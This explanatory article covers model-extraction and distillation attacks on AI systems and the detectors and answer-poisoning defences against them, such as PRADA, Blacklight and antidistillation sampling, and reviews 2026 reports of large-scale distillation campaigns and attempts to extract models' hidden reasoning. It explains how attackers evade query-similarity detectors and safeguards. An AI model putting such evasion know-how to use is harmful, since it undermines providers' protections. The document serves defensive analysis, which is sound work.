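Real attacks usually need more queries than the minimum, because an answer the attacker could have guessed carries less information. Tramèr and colleagues needed fifty times as many queries when the model did not return probabilities, but even that increase would have raised the cost of their more expensive attack on Amazon from 15 cents to only $7.50.

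Withholding information hinders attackers only up to a point, because honest customers need the right label, and every label shows which side of the decision boundary an input is on. Some customers also need the probability. A bank that wants a person to review doubtful payments can't pick them out if the API returns only "fraud" or "not fraud".

Limiting the number of queries also slows an attacker. At 1,000 queries a day, one customer would need over three months to collect the 108,200 labels that Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a small neural network. However, the limit works only if the provider can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

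Providers of language models can withhold less. They can hide the probabilities, but customers are paying for the text, and a competitor can train a model on it. Providers can still hide the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps that many recent models write before the final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information missing from the answer, which makes them especially valuable for training another model.

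In an internal study, OpenAI trained some student models on a teacher model's exact reasoning and others only on what users normally see, which includes summaries of the reasoning. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Hiding the reasoning can make a copy worse, but someone copying the model can still train on everything users see.

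### Comparing queries with earlier ones

A single query rarely looks suspicious, so defenders compare queries with one another. PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this separately for each customer. For every new query $x$ that receives label $c$, it finds the distance to the most similar of that customer's stored queries with the same label:

$$d_{\min}(x)=\min_{x'\in G_c}\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

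Here $G_c$ is the set of those stored queries. Juuti and colleagues found that an ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). PRADA calculates a standard statistic that is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and lower when they don't. It raises an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

PRADA can detect the attack by Papernot and colleagues because the attack submits slightly altered copies of earlier images. With 784 pixels and a change of 0.1 to each, a new image is at most $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ from the image it came from. Separately written digits are usually further apart, so the small distances form a separate cluster and the distribution of distances no longer looks like a bell curve. In tests, PRADA detected all the earlier copying attacks with no false alarms.

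Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Markov Games*, point out that this approach assumes that the defender can link queries to a particular person and that attackers don't work together much.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner focused on attackers who search for an adversarial example by submitting many slightly different versions of one picture. Their detector uses a neural network $e$ to convert each picture into a short list of numbers, and they trained this network to give similar lists to slightly altered copies. It then calculates the average distance from a new query to its $k$ nearest neighbours among the stored ones:

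$$\bar d(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert_2$$

If the average is too small, the provider can close the account. With $k=50$, an attacker might send about 50 similar queries before the detector had enough neighbours to detect the attack. An attack that took 1,000 queries would then use up about 20 accounts, so the detector would make the attack more expensive even if it didn't stop it.

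Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, compares queries from all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, computes a hash of every overlapping run of pixels, and keeps a fixed number of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. Suppose two images have only eight pixels each:

| | Pixel values | Rounded down to a multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 12, 61, 118, 203, 240, 97, 33, 145 | 0, 50, 100, 200, 200, 50, 0, 100 |
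| Second image | 14, 58, 121, 199, 240, 97, 33, 145 | 0, 50, 100, 150, 200, 50, 0, 100 |

Four pixels differ, but after rounding only one does. Each image contains six overlapping runs of three pixels, and three of the six are identical in both, so half the hashes match. Blacklight uses longer runs, which makes accidental matches between unrelated photographs unlikely. If a new image shares enough hashes with any earlier one, Blacklight rejects it. Looking up hashes is much faster than measuring distances to millions of stored images. In its developers' tests, Blacklight detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries.

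Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers who adapted to such detectors could defeat them. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that defenders still need detection as well as a more robust model, but that the detector must also adapt to the attacker.

False alarms are also a problem, because honest users send near-identical images when they upload several shots of the same scene or frames from a video. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also rejects more of these users.

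Similarity between queries is also an unreliable sign of some kinds of copying. Wallace and colleagues copied commercial translators using ordinary sentences, which needn't resemble one another. Legitimate chatbot queries, however, often look alike, because thousands of people ask the same question or use an app that adds the same instructions to every request. A provider of language models therefore has to consider which accounts are acting together and what they seem to be collecting, as well as how similar their queries are.

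### Answers that spoil a copy

A provider can also try to make its answers less useful for training. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed this for classifiers in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). When someone trains a copy on a classifier's probabilities, each answer pushes the copy's parameters in some direction. The defender looks for an altered answer $\tilde y$, close to the true answer $y$, that pushes in as different a direction as possible:

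$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert\frac{g(\tilde y)}{\lVert g(\tilde y)\rVert}-\frac{g(y)}{\lVert g(y)\rVert}\right\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \lVert\tilde y-y\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

Here $g(y)$ is the direction in which answer $y$ pushes the copy, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the altered answer can be from the true one. The defender can't see the attacker's copy, so it does these calculations on a stand-in model.

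For example, suppose a copy currently gives a picture the probabilities in the first row of this table. In standard training, the push on each of the copy's scores is the answer it receives minus its own probability:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copy's current probabilities | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the true answer | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
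| Altered answer | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Push from the altered answer | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.12 |

The two pushes are at right angles, since $0.30\times0.03+0.10\times0.15-0.20\times0.12=0$. The true answer would teach the copy that the picture shows a cat, but the altered answer barely changes the score for "cat" and raises the score for "fox". The defender pulls two gradients apart, which is the reverse of gradient matching.

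The altered answer still ranks "cat" first, so a customer who needs only the label is unaffected. But a customer who relies on the probabilities would think a fox almost as likely as a cat, when the model's real estimate for a fox was 10%. An attacker could also ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, and the defence would then be no more effective than returning labels alone. Letting the defence change the label as well would hinder the attacker more, but it would give some honest customers wrong answers.

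Orekondy and colleagues reported that their defence increased the copy's error by a factor of up to 85. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a factor of 85 is possible only if the copy was wrong less than 1.2% of the time without the defence. The result must therefore come from an easy task, and it is weak evidence of how well the defence works on harder ones.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Whenever the model chooses its next token, the provider adjusts the score of each candidate $v$:

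$$\text{score}(v)=\log p(v)+\lambda\,\Delta(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $\Delta(v)$ is an estimate of how much training on that token would increase a student model's error on a chosen task, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the provider gives to harming the student. Suppose two tokens would continue a sentence equally well, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64. A reader may not notice the change, but over many tokens it makes the text worse training data.

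Savani and colleagues compared their method with making the model's choice of words more random. For a similar loss in the model's own accuracy on maths problems, their method harmed the students much more. However, the estimate $\Delta$ comes from a proxy student, so the defence depends on the effect transferring to the real student, just as poison designed on a substitute model must transfer to its target.

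In both methods, the defender poisons the attacker's training data. Anyone who trains a model on a competitor's answers relies on data that the competitor has a motive to corrupt.

This defence may also harm honest users. Altering every answer makes the model slightly worse for all of them, while altering only the answers to suspicious accounts will affect some honest users by mistake. They may never notice an altered answer, whereas a refusal would tell them that something had gone wrong. Outside researchers would be especially likely to come under suspicion, because testing a model with thousands of similar questions can look much like distillation.

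### Reports of large-scale copying

Several companies reported in 2026 that competitors had queried their models on a very large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on answers from its model Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

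Anthropic said that the companies wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers so that it could serve as a reward model for training. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, another Chinese company, alleging 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 fraudulent accounts over six weeks, according to CyberScoop. Google reported a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

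On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign and that the company had fully disrupted it by 28 July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by then.

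Tom's Hardware also cites a report by Anthropic from September, which alleges that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The volumes look different when divided by the number of accounts:

| Allegation | Accounts or users | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
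| Anthropic, on Alibaba | 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Anthropic, on requests relayed by Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, on the peak of the July campaign | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

A test like PRADA's, which examines one customer at a time, could detect almost nothing from four requests. Anthropic described an innocuous request for expert data analysis that became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

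The stated aim of these campaigns was to copy the models' capabilities, not to plant adversarial inputs or poison data, but they are evidence of how much querying can get past a provider. A classifier can usually be fooled with 1,000 queries, and at that rate 16 million exchanges would cover 16,000 attacks. Attacks on language models may need more, but someone mapping a model for one purpose would probably send far fewer queries than a company collecting training data, and would be harder to notice.

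Moonshot makes its Kimi models openly available, so if one of them did learn a lot from Claude, an attacker could also use it as a substitute for Claude, much as Vicuna may have served as one for OpenAI's models. Its usefulness as a substitute would depend partly on how much it learned from Claude, which is in dispute.

### The US advisory and the denials

The US government made the broadest accusation in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies recommend three measures to US developers:

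1. Detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
2. Subtly alter the responses to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from them.
3. Share intelligence with other developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to models.

The second recommendation would put methods like those of Orekondy and Savani into commercial use. It may be hard to carry out, because the NSA, CISA and FBI also claim that the companies check the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures. The alterations would have to be small enough to pass those checks but large enough to harm the student model.

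The advisory alleges that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its V3 and R1 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had released R1. The agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so when they list the models.

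Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation, and that some had highlighted the model's technical innovations.

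The Chinese government has rejected the accusations on the companies' behalf. China's Ministry of Commerce said the earlier claims about Kimi K3 lacked a factual basis, and that Chinese models had come out very close to the American ones and led them in some capabilities. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation was common, including in the United States, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

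A note accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. These claims can both be true, since companies often distil their own models, as Anthropic acknowledges. But the fact that distillation is widespread is not evidence that Chinese companies didn't distil American models.

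Outsiders can't easily judge between the two sides. Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but outsiders can't inspect most of that material. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to give more details "for security reasons". OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded.

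Even proof that a company had sent the queries wouldn't show how much they had improved its model. Showing that would require evidence from the company's training process, such as the data it used or a comparison of models trained with and without the answers.

### The safeguards and what outsiders have checked

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested from Claude by an estimated 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. It doesn't cover final answers, which distillers can also train on. Anthropic also can't fully measure the reduction, since it may not recognise every distiller.

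The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes Anthropic's safeguards as controls on reasoning data, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for repeat offenders. The company said it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and given up significant revenue.

It also reported that the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, legitimate requests could make up a large share of those it blocks. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100,000 come from distillers, and its classifier catches 99% of those. It would block 99,000 requests from distillers and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 99,900 from everyone else, so just over half of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

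The French technology site Clubic reports in *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when Claude produced no answer. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but some honest customers may also be charged when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake. Some developers also had to change their software to comply with the new restrictions.

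OpenAI published its own results on 20 November. It had automated attackers try to extract hidden reasoning from two of its models, and measured how often they succeeded:

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The attackers adapted to the defences, which makes this a better test than repeating a fixed list of known attacks. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that the results combine six attacking models. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show which of OpenAI's measures caused the difference.

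If the first row applied to each attempt separately, an attacker would have needed about two attempts per success before the update and about 500 afterwards. That increase would matter much more to a company that wanted millions of examples than to someone who needed only a few. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI still acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, so the attempts have evidently continued.

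According to Clubic, Anthropic measured its reductions in internal evaluations and doesn't know how long its safeguards will withstand new techniques. OpenAI also describes its test as internal.

In early July, independent researchers found that they could obtain hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they had reported to it. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. This supports the claim that the companies blocked those attacks, but it doesn't verify the percentages that Anthropic and OpenAI published months later or show who was behind the campaigns.
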